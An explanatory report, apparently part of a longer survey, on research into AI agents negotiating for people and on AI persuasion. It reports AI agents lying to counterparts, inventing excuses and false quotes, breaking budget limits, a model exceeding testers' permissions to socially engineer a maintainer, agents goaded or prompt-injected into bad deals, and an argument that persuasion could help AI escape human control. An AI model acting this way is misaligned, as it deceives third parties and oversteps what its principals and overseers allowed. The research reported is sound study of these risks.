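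Anthropic returned to the question in *Project Swap* (2026), five months after publishing Project Deal. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents negotiated over who would take home which book. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, which makes the result less dependent on a few lucky deals. Again, the choice of model affected the negotiations more than the instructions did.

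### What an agent knows about its principal

The agents in Project Swap traded well but often lacked the information to trade for the right books. Each participant had chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and had separately ranked ten books. When Anthropic asked the agents to rank the same books, they put 61% of pairs in the same order as their participants had.

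Ten books make 45 pairs, and the typical agent got about 27 of them right, while guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agent was still wrong about two pairs in every five. Anthropic concludes that missing information about the participants, more than poor trading, was the main reason the market fell short.

In a more expensive example from Project Deal, one employee's agent bought him the exact model of snowboard he already owned. Anthropic was impressed by how accurately the agent had judged his taste, but the agent had missed that he already had one. A better bargainer would have got a lower price but still made the duplicate purchase.

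A stronger model can get closer to the counterpart's reservation price, but it can't reliably infer from a short chat what its own user would give up for a lower price or faster delivery. Interviewing the user for longer or asking a question before the final purchase would help, but either would use some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Larger sums and a different set of models

The trades in both Anthropic experiments were small, and all the agents came from one company. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated deals over electronics, vehicles and property, using nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. Every model bargained with every other model, and with a copy of itself, as both buyer and seller. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The buyer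 had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. Across 50 products, the design comes to about 20,000 negotiations of up to 30 rounds each.

OpenAI's o3 was the strongest on price, both as a buyer and as a seller, and the much older GPT-3.5 was the weakest. Within the Qwen family, larger models generally did better than smaller ones. To measure the gap in money, Zhu and colleagues first had two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong bargainer, negotiate with each other. The copies settled on average 6.1% below the retail price. When GPT-3.5 replaced the seller, the discount rose to 17.4% and the average payment fell by 14%. When GPT-3.5 replaced the buyer, the discount fell to 3.0% and the average payment rose by 2%.

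The 14% is a fall in the seller's revenue, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as a loss of earnings. The percentage fall in profit would be larger. Suppose a shop buys an appliance for $80 and normally sells it for $100. If a weak agent sells it for 14% less, at $86, the shop's profit drops from $20 to $6, a fall of 70%.

The averages come from the 39 cases that all seven pairings of models completed. The average payment in the baseline was about $1.4 million, so expensive property must dominate these averages. They don't show that a person buying headphones through a weak agent would overpay by 2%.

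In this simulation, the seller's model mattered far more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model altered the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller's model altered it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. Project Deal found that the two sides' advantages were about equal. A possible explanation is that a shop can stick to its published retail price, so the discount depends mostly on how readily the seller gives way, whereas a second-hand bicycle has no published price, so both agents have to argue about what it is worth.

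Sellers that hold out for high prices can earn less overall because they lose sales. As a seller, o3 got good prices but closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit margin per sale but also lost too many sales. GPT-4.1 balanced price and sales volume best and earned over 13 times as much in total as GPT-3.5, though that multiple overstates the difference because GPT-3.5's margins were very thin.

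Project Deal's volunteers worked for an AI company and were willing to let a machine sell their belongings, which probably made them more satisfied than the public would be. Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Their enthusiasm is unlikely to have caused the price gap, because Anthropic assigned the models at random. The small stakes matter less than they would in an experiment on people, since a model loses nothing of its own whether the item is a toy dog or a house. But the people the models represent would presumably check a house purchase more carefully than a $12 sale.

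Anthropic also sells the models it compared, so it has an interest in showing that the more expensive one is worth its price. But Zhu and colleagues had earlier found an effect in the same direction with other companies' models, so there is fairly strong evidence that a better bargaining agent shifts money towards its principal. It is still unclear how large the shift would be in an ordinary market. A better agent need not be larger or more expensive, since Tabacof and Joglekar trained small seller models that beat frontier models.

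### People against agents

Many of the parties that AI agents negotiate with are still human. *PieArena* tested agents against people at the end of an MBA negotiation course. Each side received private information about its preferences and limits, exchanged messages for up to six rounds, and scored points according to the contract. The study separates the total "pie", like the $30 in the lamp sale, from each side's share of it.

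The share decides who has negotiated better, but raw shares can mislead, because one role may be easier than the other and speaking first may help. *PieArena* therefore fits a model in which the expected difference between the two shares is

g(skill of A − skill of B + effect of speaking first + effect of the role)

where g is an S-shaped curve that keeps very large skill gaps from having unlimited effects. The skill scores that best fit all the results make up the ranking.

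*PieArena* reports that GPT-5, which was no longer the newest model when the study appeared in February 2026, matched or outperformed students in negotiation exercises. In one exercise, students completed 89 sessions negotiating the sale of a property to a language model. They always played the seller, so a poor result in that exercise alone could reflect a difficult role as much as a strong opponent. A second exercise, with 55 completed sessions, covered a job offer with several terms. It is more informative because students played both roles and their teachers had coached them on this type of problem immediately beforehand.

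These were still class exercises. An experienced negotiator with a bonus at stake, or one free to phone a colleague and come back next week, might do better. But many people who deal with a company's agent have had less training than these students.

The same study shows that Opus 4.5, the winner in Project Deal, was not a particularly good negotiator by human standards, so it may have won only because it was better than Haiku. In another job-offer case, 23 pairs of students created joint gains that averaged 0.874 on a normalised scale. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.960, and two copies of Opus 4.5 scored 0.800, significantly worse than the students. The scale does not measure how the two sides divided those gains, so it does not show who would have done better in a negotiation over price alone.

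Extra software closed much of the gap. *PieArena* gave each model one module for tracking what the other side seemed to know and want, and another for planning the next round. Opus 4.5's score rose to 0.903, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, rose from 0.754 to 0.860. With the modules, no model did significantly worse than the students, though the strongest models' scores hardly changed. If such software also narrows the gap in how gains are divided, and not only in their total size, people with cheap models could use it to make up some of their disadvantage. Unequal access would then be less worrying than Project Deal suggests.

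### Deals the principal had ruled out

An agent that bargains poorly gets a disappointing price, but one its principal would still accept. An agent can also mishandle its instructions and agree to a deal they forbid.

Zhu and colleagues set their lowest budget below the shop's cost, so that no price would work for both sides. For example, if a shop paid $100 for an item and the buyer has $80, any price the buyer can afford is a loss for the shop. The agents should have walked away, and their instructions told them to reject invalid deals. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, still sold below cost in nearly 18.5% of cases at this budget.

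Across all five budgets, the percentages for some of the models were as follows.

| | Buyer exceeded budget | Seller went below cost |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |

The weakest bargainers broke the most limits, but the pattern is not consistent among stronger ones. As a buyer, o3 won the biggest discounts but exceeded its budget over seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini, perhaps partly because GPT-4o-mini closed fewer deals of any kind. Even so, an agent that negotiates good prices may still exceed its limits, and a company that tests only for savings could miss this.

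These rates are not forecasts, because the models are old and impossible budgets are rarer in real shopping than in an experiment built around them. All the models kept within budget when the budget was at least the retail price. Poorer customers are the most likely to have a budget that is too low, because they more often want something they can't quite afford.

Some agents failed in the opposite way. They kept asking for a discount after the seller had named a final price, until the 30 rounds ran out. This wastes time and computing power but does not spend the principal's money. *PieArena* tried to exclude models with this kind of weakness before its main tests. It began with 326 models and required candidates to walk away reliably from a negotiation with no acceptable deal. The 13 models in its final comparison are therefore a select group, and a company that picks a model without a similar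 test will probably get worse results.

Arithmetic errors can also lead to bad deals. *PieArena* found that models differed in how accurately they calculated, which matters when a contract has several terms. An agent that adds up salary, bonus and moving costs wrongly may calculate that an offer meets its instructions and accept it, even though no deal would have been better. Neither a fixed spending cap nor a signed mandate covering only the price would catch that mistake.

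### Getting an agent to give itself away

Zhu and colleagues noticed that some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the retail price, even though both sides knew that price. In the conversations, the seller asked early on how much the buyer could spend. The buyer's agent answered, despite instructions not to reveal the budget unless necessary. The seller then made an offer close to that figure, and the buyer accepted because it was within budget. The newer OpenAI models and both DeepSeek models avoided this mistake.

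The seller's question was legitimate. Human salespeople ask it every day, and sensible customers avoid answering it. The buyer's agent mistakenly treated its budget as a target price, when the principal had meant it only as an upper limit.

Buyers' agents with larger budgets also tended to accept the first price within budget. Zhu and colleagues found that average discounts were almost nine percentage points higher at the lowest budget than at the highest. Some of that gap comes from the test's design, since a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can't make a valid purchase without a discount. But a principal would still be wise to set the agent's budget at the most they want to pay for the item, which may be much less than they can afford.

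Newer agents can also reveal too much. In Project Deal, Rowan's cowboy agent advertised for a bicycle and said it had "up to $100" to spend. The seller's agent asked for only $75 and they settled on $65, so the disclosure may have cost Rowan nothing, but a more ruthless seller could have used it.

Manipulation works by deceiving the other side or exploiting its weaknesses, rather than persuading it with reasons and true information. Some attacks use prompt injection, as in the MIT contest. Others are purely social, as when Anthropic employees goaded an agent running a shop in their office into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Neither kind of attack requires the attacker to be a better bargainer in the ordinary sense, because it stops the agent from pursuing its principal's interests.

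The most successful bargaining agent is therefore not necessarily the hardest to exploit. Project Deal offers little evidence on this, because Anthropic did not make its market especially adversarial and the traders were colleagues who had to meet afterwards. Anthropic expects companies to have stronger incentives, and warns of attempts to make agents reveal secrets or take unwanted actions. It also warns that sellers may design listings to catch an agent's attention, much as websites now compete for human attention. Such listings could steer an agent towards a bad purchase before any haggling begins.

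### Lying to the counterpart

In the lamp sale, the buyer can refuse to reveal that their limit is $80. Both sides expect this kind of concealment. If the buyer says the limit is $60, that is a lie. The distinction matters for agents because it is reasonable to instruct an agent to protect a reservation price, and the agent may do so by concealing the price or by lying about it.

*PieArena* measured how often models lied in its negotiations. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40%, GPT-5.2 about 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 32%, while the rates for xAI's models were in the single digits or low teens. Lying does not seem necessary for good results, since xAI's Grok 4 was one of only three models that, without extra software, created significantly larger joint gains than pairs of students. Lying could still help in negotiations over price alone, where there is nothing to gain by cooperating.

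Agents also make false statements that no one wanted. In Project Deal, one employee's agent offered a colleague a free day with her dog. During the arrangements, an agent apologised for its slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a person chatting online, and says that such inventions show the risk of running a system like this without further safeguards. The employees did get together with the dog, and no harm came of the false excuse, but an agent could equally invent a rival bidder or a fault in the goods.

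People have less reason to correct an agent that lies for them than one that overspends. They will eventually see the bill if it overspends, but if it lies, they may see only a good price. The lie harms the counterpart, who has no access to the agent's instructions and may never learn that the claim was false.

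## How models choose what to say to change minds

A speaker can change someone's mind by lying, as when a negotiator understates a budget, or by choosing which true information to provide. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out the limits of the second method in their 2011 theory of *Bayesian persuasion*. Their best-known example is a prosecutor who wants convictions trying to persuade a judge who wants correct verdicts.

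### Sixty convictions from thirty guilty defendants

Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and both the prosecutor and the judge know this. The judge convicts anyone whose probability of guilt is at least 50%. Without further evidence, that probability is 30% for every defendant, so the judge acquits them all. A perfect test for guilt would get the prosecutor 30 convictions.

A worse test gets more. The prosecutor may choose the test but has to report its result honestly, and picks one that comes back positive for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

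P(guilty | positive) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The judge knows exactly how the test works and still convicts everyone who tests positive, which is 60 people.

No test could lead the judge to convict more than 60% of defendants. Any test that raises the probability of guilt for some defendants lowers it for others, so the average stays at 30%. If the judge convicts a share x of the defendants, each with at least a 50% probability of guilt, then 0.5x can be at most 0.3, so x can be at most 0.6.

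The judge gains nothing from the evidence. The verdicts are right in 70 cases (the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones who tested negative), but acquitting everyone would also have been right in 70.

The prosecutor succeeds by reasoning about the judge. If the judge demanded 90% certainty, this test would win no convictions, and the best possible test would win 33. The method also depends on the prosecutor fixing the test in advance and being unable to hide the result. A chatbot makes no such commitment, so it can look at the evidence first and mention only what helps its case. A wary listener should therefore trust the chatbot less than the judge trusts the test.

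### Rewarding a model when its listener gives way

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) turned the theory into a benchmark. One model, the sender, argues for a claim taken from collections of human debates. Another, the receiver, then picks one of seven positions, from strongly oppose (1) to strongly support (7). The sender's score is how far the receiver moved. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver, DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.23 points with a single message and 1.27 over three rounds. GPT-4o gained 0.06 and 0.62.

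The same score can serve as a training reward:

reward = value of the receiver's final position − value expected without persuasion

Cheng and You used it to train a very small model, Llama-3.2-3B, as the sender, by reinforcement learning on about 2,700 examples. During training, the receiver was always Llama-3.1-8B, which did not learn. They then tested the sender on two other receivers. These are its average gains over three rounds with one of the two training algorithms they tried; the other did about as well.

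| Receiver | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The improvement carried over to unfamiliar receivers, so it did not depend only on a quirk of the sender's training partner. But the choice of receiver mattered far more than the training. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama, a result that reflects how easily Mistral was persuaded more than the skill of either sender. Cheng and You also recruited 45 people to judge whether the receiver's changes of position in 149 transcripts were reasonable. They found the changes reasonable on the whole, but nobody tried to persuade the participants themselves.

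Cheng and You describe their framework as truthful persuasion, but the reward depends only on the receiver's final position. A sender would therefore get the same reward for a lie as for an equally effective honest argument. And because the receiver doesn't learn, it can't become suspicious of a sender that has misled it before.

Real listeners also depart from Bayes' rule, and a good persuader allows for this. In one standard model, people give evidence too much or too little weight:

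odds of guilt afterwards = odds before × (strength of the evidence)^β

With β = 1 this is Bayes' rule. The prosecutor's positive result has a strength of 7/3, because guilty defendants test positive 7/3 times as often as innocent ones. A judge with β = 0.5 would raise the odds of guilt from 3/7 to only about 0.65, a probability of 40%, and would acquit everyone. A prosecutor who knew this would switch to a test that wrongly flagged only about 13 innocent people, and would win 43 convictions.

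In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on this kind of problem with trial records from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Models that practised on a range of imperfect simulated judges changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models that practised only on Bayesian judges, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini. This is fairly direct evidence that modelling the listener helps, but the gain is modest and all the listeners were machines.

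### What moves people

The largest test on people is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. They asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with one of 19 models, and rate it again. They instructed the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, the models shifted opinion by 9.4 points.

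The design let the researchers change one feature at a time and measure how many points it added.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Reward model picks each reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
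| Reward model picks each reply (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so the gap between them probably comes from *post-training*, the later stage in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour.

The reward model used by Hackenburg and colleagues is the closest parallel here to Cheng and You's method. It is a copy of GPT-4o that they trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to forecast how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one with the highest forecast. A forecast trained on people's past reactions can be used to grade an argument before it is sent, but not a bargaining offer. Selecting replies this way raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to 9, matching the much larger GPT-4o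 of August 2024. Training models to copy 9,000 successful conversations made no measurable difference.

The persuasive versions made more claims, and each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The instruction to use facts and evidence was more persuasive than seven alternatives, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values.

However, the facts were often wrong. Across the whole study, 81% of claims were broadly accurate, but telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts cut its accuracy from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI combining the most persuasive options would shift opinion by 15.9 points. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average version made between five and six, 16% of them inaccurate. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation would rise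 from about one to between six and seven.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that the false claims may appear because a model asked for more and more facts runs out of reliable ones. The institute is a British government body, and some of its researchers worked on the study. If so, a developer could limit the damage by rewarding accuracy as well as persuasion, though this would probably make the model somewhat less persuasive.

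### Debaters, canvassers and a slower machine

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good human persuaders, who also use facts, could match AI. It compared six frontier models to increasingly skilled groups of people in 18,978 typed conversations. The listeners did not know whether they were talking to a person. The best persuader in each expert group could win £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

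| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. Their coaching let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. The coaching may have made them slightly more persuasive, but the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

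The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore limited the AI to messages of about human length, sent at human speed. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

The researchers conclude that the AI's advantage comes from the volume of information, and the rest of their data mostly agrees. But volume can't be the only factor. Coaching raised the debaters' output by 1.6 claims, a reported 54%, so coached debaters must have made only four or five claims per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. The debaters' claims were apparently more persuasive individually, perhaps because they picked the right ones.

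The experiment also handicapped the humans in ways a real campaign would not. They could not paste in prepared text, and the canvassers had presumably learned to persuade by speaking. All the persuaders were strangers to their listeners, so the results do not show that an AI would be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Claude Opus 4.6 also performed most consistently against the human experts.

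### How much it helps to know the listener

Many warnings about AI persuasion concern *microtargeting*, tailoring a message to what the sender knows about the recipient. Early evidence conflicted. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched a reader's psychological profile. Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from tailoring political messages to demographic data, but they cautioned in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

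The best-known evidence for tailoring has since weakened. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) paired 900 people with either GPT-4 or another person for ten-minute debates on subjects such as school uniforms. Some opponents also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. With that information, GPT-4 raised the odds of a participant moving towards its side by 81% compared with a human opponent who lacked it. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64% (1.81/2.81) of the cases where the two differed.

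That figure compares an informed AI with an uninformed person, so it mixes the effect of the information with the effect of the AI. The fair test of personalisation compares GPT-4 with the information to GPT-4 without it. Salvi and colleagues originally reported the difference between these two as statistically significant. In an *Author Correction* published in September 2026, they reported that they had made a calculation error and that the difference, a 49% increase in the odds, could be due to chance. The true effect could be anything from a slight disadvantage to more than a doubling of the odds.

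The far larger study in *Science* tested several kinds of personalisation and found no effect above one point. Tailoring arguments to someone's age and party probably adds little when a model already argues well. None of these experiments tested an assistant with much more information about a person, such as one that has read their messages for a year.

The debates also suggest that a model's persuasiveness doesn't depend only on how much it writes. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and it did at least as well as its human opponents, who wrote more.

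### Strategic reasoning remains mixed up with the rest

The best-supported way for a model to change opinions about policy is to give more information. Post-training has nearly as much support, and works partly by making models produce more information. Personalisation has much less. None of the experiments on people has isolated the effect of strategic reasoning about the listener.

Conversation persuades people more than a fixed message does, which could be because the model adapts to their replies or because a conversation delivers more facts. The reward model's effect is harder to explain by added facts. On the open models, it added only about 1.15 claims per conversation, and at 0.3 points each, those claims would account for roughly a third of a point of its 2.3-point gain. Something else about the replies it chose moved people, perhaps that they suited the listener better or were just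 clearer.

A model can score well on persuasion by choosing arguments that suit the listener, or by making so many arguments that one happens to suit them. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving two copies of a model the same facts and the same number of words, and letting only one see the listener's replies. Until someone runs it, we can't treat a high persuasion score as a measure of strategic skill.

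Length of contact is the least understood factor in AI persuasion. The slowed AI and the fast one held conversations of about the same length, so extra turns did not cause the gap between them. Weeks or months of contact may work differently. In a December 2025 talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen of the AI Security Institute described longer studies in which people wanted more AI companionship while enjoying it less. People became most attached to models that sought a relationship moderately rather than intensely. Whether attached users are also easier to persuade is a separate question that matters for companies selling AI companions.

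### From opinions to signatures and money

Campaigns usually want people to act, and facts seem less useful for that. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament. To sign a petition, people had to go to a separate website and give their real name and email address. A persuasive conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

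The versions that changed the most minds did not collect the most signatures. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for collecting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act gained 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the strategies gained 23.7. The researchers found no correlation between effects on attitudes and on behaviour, but they had only 15 versions in one study and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

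They offer the plausible explanation that attitudes changed mostly among people who had disagreed with the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A persuader therefore has to work out whether a listener needs convincing or only prompting to act. A model that could make this strategic judgement reliably would reserve its facts for sceptics.

Donations followed a similar pattern. In the last of the experiments against experts, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Each listener had a £1 bonus and could give away any part of it. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and Claude by about 21p. Claude did use facts in this experiment, to explain what a donation achieves. The sums were small and the decisions easy, so the result is poor evidence about whether an AI could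 talk someone into a large monthly gift.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether people can inspect and reject the reasons they are given. The prosecutor is persuading, however selfishly, when the judge is fully informed about the test. Using the same test but letting the judge believe that a positive result proves guilt would be manipulation, even though every reported result is still true.

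Harm is easier to identify when the AI has a hidden aim. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 233 people made either financial decisions, such as purchases, or emotional ones, such as how to settle a conflict. They tested whether AI could exploit people's biases and emotional weaknesses to steer them towards harmful choices, and concluded that people are susceptible. The sample is small and split between groups, so the study is better evidence that the danger exists than of how large it is. But it directly examines whether people chose badly, which the political experiments can't do because nobody can say which view on housing policy is the harmful one.

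Persuasion that relies on a large number of facts is harder to classify. Listeners can in principle check every claim, but few people can check 37 in 15 minutes. In the experiments against experts, how strongly listeners felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. When listeners can't tell true claims from false ones, an operator who sends claims without checking them is careless, and one who sends them knowing that a third are false is manipulating people, even if no one told the model to lie.

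### Persuasion in a good cause

Persuasive power need not be harmful. A prosecutor who wanted correct verdicts would use the same skill to choose the perfect test, and the judge would get all 100 cases right. The harm in the original story comes from the prosecutor and the judge wanting different things.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI conversations talked people out of conspiracy beliefs, and others in which they talked people into them. They add that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with rich ones, and that conversations full of facts could leave citizens better informed. Whether citizens end up better informed depends on what the AI replaces. Some of the models in their experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, and a good deal of ordinary campaigning is already misleading.

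The fundraising result leaves room for doubt, even though Save the Children is a good cause. Listeners gave more on the spot, but when they received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had detectably affected what they gave. People who had come to care about the cause might have given more the second time as well. Some may simply have yielded to a skilful request. A fair check on any persuader, human or machine, is whether people still approve of their decision after they have had time to think about it, and a follow-up survey could ask them.

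### Misuse outside the laboratory

The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a December summary of two years' work with more than 80,000 participants, lists examples of actual misuse from the past year. People running influence operations have used AI to produce content quickly and in many languages. Extremist groups have used it to expand recruitment, and state-linked workers have used it to build false identities and get hired by Western companies. Reports of misuse mostly describe uses like these rather than long arguments with one listener.

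The institute notes that such examples don't show how effective the influence was. A count of posts wouldn't show that either, because it measures output and not belief. When the *Science* study came out, the AI Security Institute saw little evidence that anyone was using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously at scale. Covert influence operations have since reportedly begun using AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, which is much closer to what the experiments tested.

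### The case for doubt

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's success in persuasion experiments has not carried over to the real world, where its effects are not visible. If every campaign and intelligence agency had access to persuasion better than any expert's, those effects ought to be visible by now. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, published by the research organisation Forethought, also thinks that AI probably does not yet beat professionals outside the laboratory.

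One reason may be that the effects fade. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the listeners again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level that could be zero. The AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points.

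The sceptics' strongest point is probably that people may decline to listen. Every participant in these studies had signed up for a paid survey, and few voters will spend 14 minutes arguing with an AI model about policy without being paid. Most campaigns struggle to get anyone's attention, and a better argument does not solve that problem.

None of these experiments had two AIs argue opposite sides to the same person, as competing campaigns might. If both parties in an election use equally good models, the effects may largely cancel out, much as the price advantages of buyers and sellers did when both had Opus. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then shift to the companies that supply the models, since they decide which positions a model will argue for.

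Larger effects are still possible. Political campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters, but nobody will know whether the messages worked unless the campaigns compare the people they contacted with similar people they didn't. Tadepalli himself cites experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI conversations moved voters several times as much as typical political advertisements. A fading effect also matters less if the AI can try again every week at almost no cost, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots weekly without being paid to. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (December 2026), Linch argues that AI influence is within the human range today but could soon go well beyond it, and could help AI systems escape human control.

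An AI can also try to persuade people when nobody has asked it to. The AI Security Institute reports that in the summer of 2026, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what its testers had allowed. Among other things, it tried to trick the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, a tactic known as social engineering.

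## What agents do when given a goal and left alone

Deceiving the maintainer was one step in that model's plan for solving the challenge. Agents working alone often reach harmful steps in this way.

An agent given a goal assesses its situation, predicts how others would respond to each action it might take, acts, and revises its plan when it sees the result. In a simulation described in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run shops and vending machines, told Claude Opus 5.5 to make as much money as it could from a business in a year. By the sixth day, Opus was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused a discount. Opus told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price.

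Opus had judged the supplier's response correctly. A planner that cares only about its goal ranks its options by

value of an action = sum over possible responses of (probability of the response × its payoff)

Suppose an AI agent is negotiating for a $100 discount. A plain request works 20% of the time and citing a false quote works 60% of the time, so the request is worth $20 on average and the lie $60. A human buyer would probably subtract something for their dislike of lying, harm to the firm's reputation and the risk of getting caught, but the lie would still be worth more unless these came to over $40. If the agent's goal mentions only money, it has no reason to subtract anything for dishonesty, apart from whatever values its developer has trained into it.

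In its *Vending-Bench 2* test, Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be judged only on its bank balance after a year. A person hired to run a vending machine would assume that the usual rules of honest trade still applied. Anthropic points out that even a request like "buy me new shoes" leaves the size, budget and deadline unstated.

Plans can also go wrong when an agent is blocked and has to revise them. In Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), six personal assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day limit for claims had passed. They could read the live web, but simulated recipients answered their emails. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to one MP's office. Claude Fable 5.1 told five organisations about the illness of the user's mother and falsely gave it as the reason for the late claim. Gemini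 3.8 Flash invented reasons why the user could not complete her bank's identity checks.

The sensible plan was to tell the user that the money was gone. Her request was ordinary, so the models are mainly at fault. In other cases, the fault lies with the wording of the instructions or with the *operator*, the person or company that starts an agent and decides what it can use.

### Running a shop

An agent left alone with a business can also be too accommodating. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of the office shop whose agent had sold tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic gave the agent newer models, a record of what each item had cost and a web browser. The agent had no means of payment, so it had to ask a person before buying anything. With this setup, the shop rarely had a week with a loss.

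Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second Claude agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop it from giving things away. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite its manager, which shared the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model. A simple requirement to look up costs and delivery times before making an offer helped more. As a result, the shopkeeper quoted higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones.

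Some mistakes could have had legal consequences. When an engineer proposed agreeing in advance on a price for January's onions, the manager drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. A colleague then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The shopkeeper also offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic attributes many of the shop's problems to training that makes models eager to help. The operator limited the damage by keeping people close enough to step in.

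Several newer models err in the other direction. Vending-Bench gives each model $500 and a vending machine to run for a year, all in simulation. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The table shows average final balances and some of the conduct that Andon Labs reports.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
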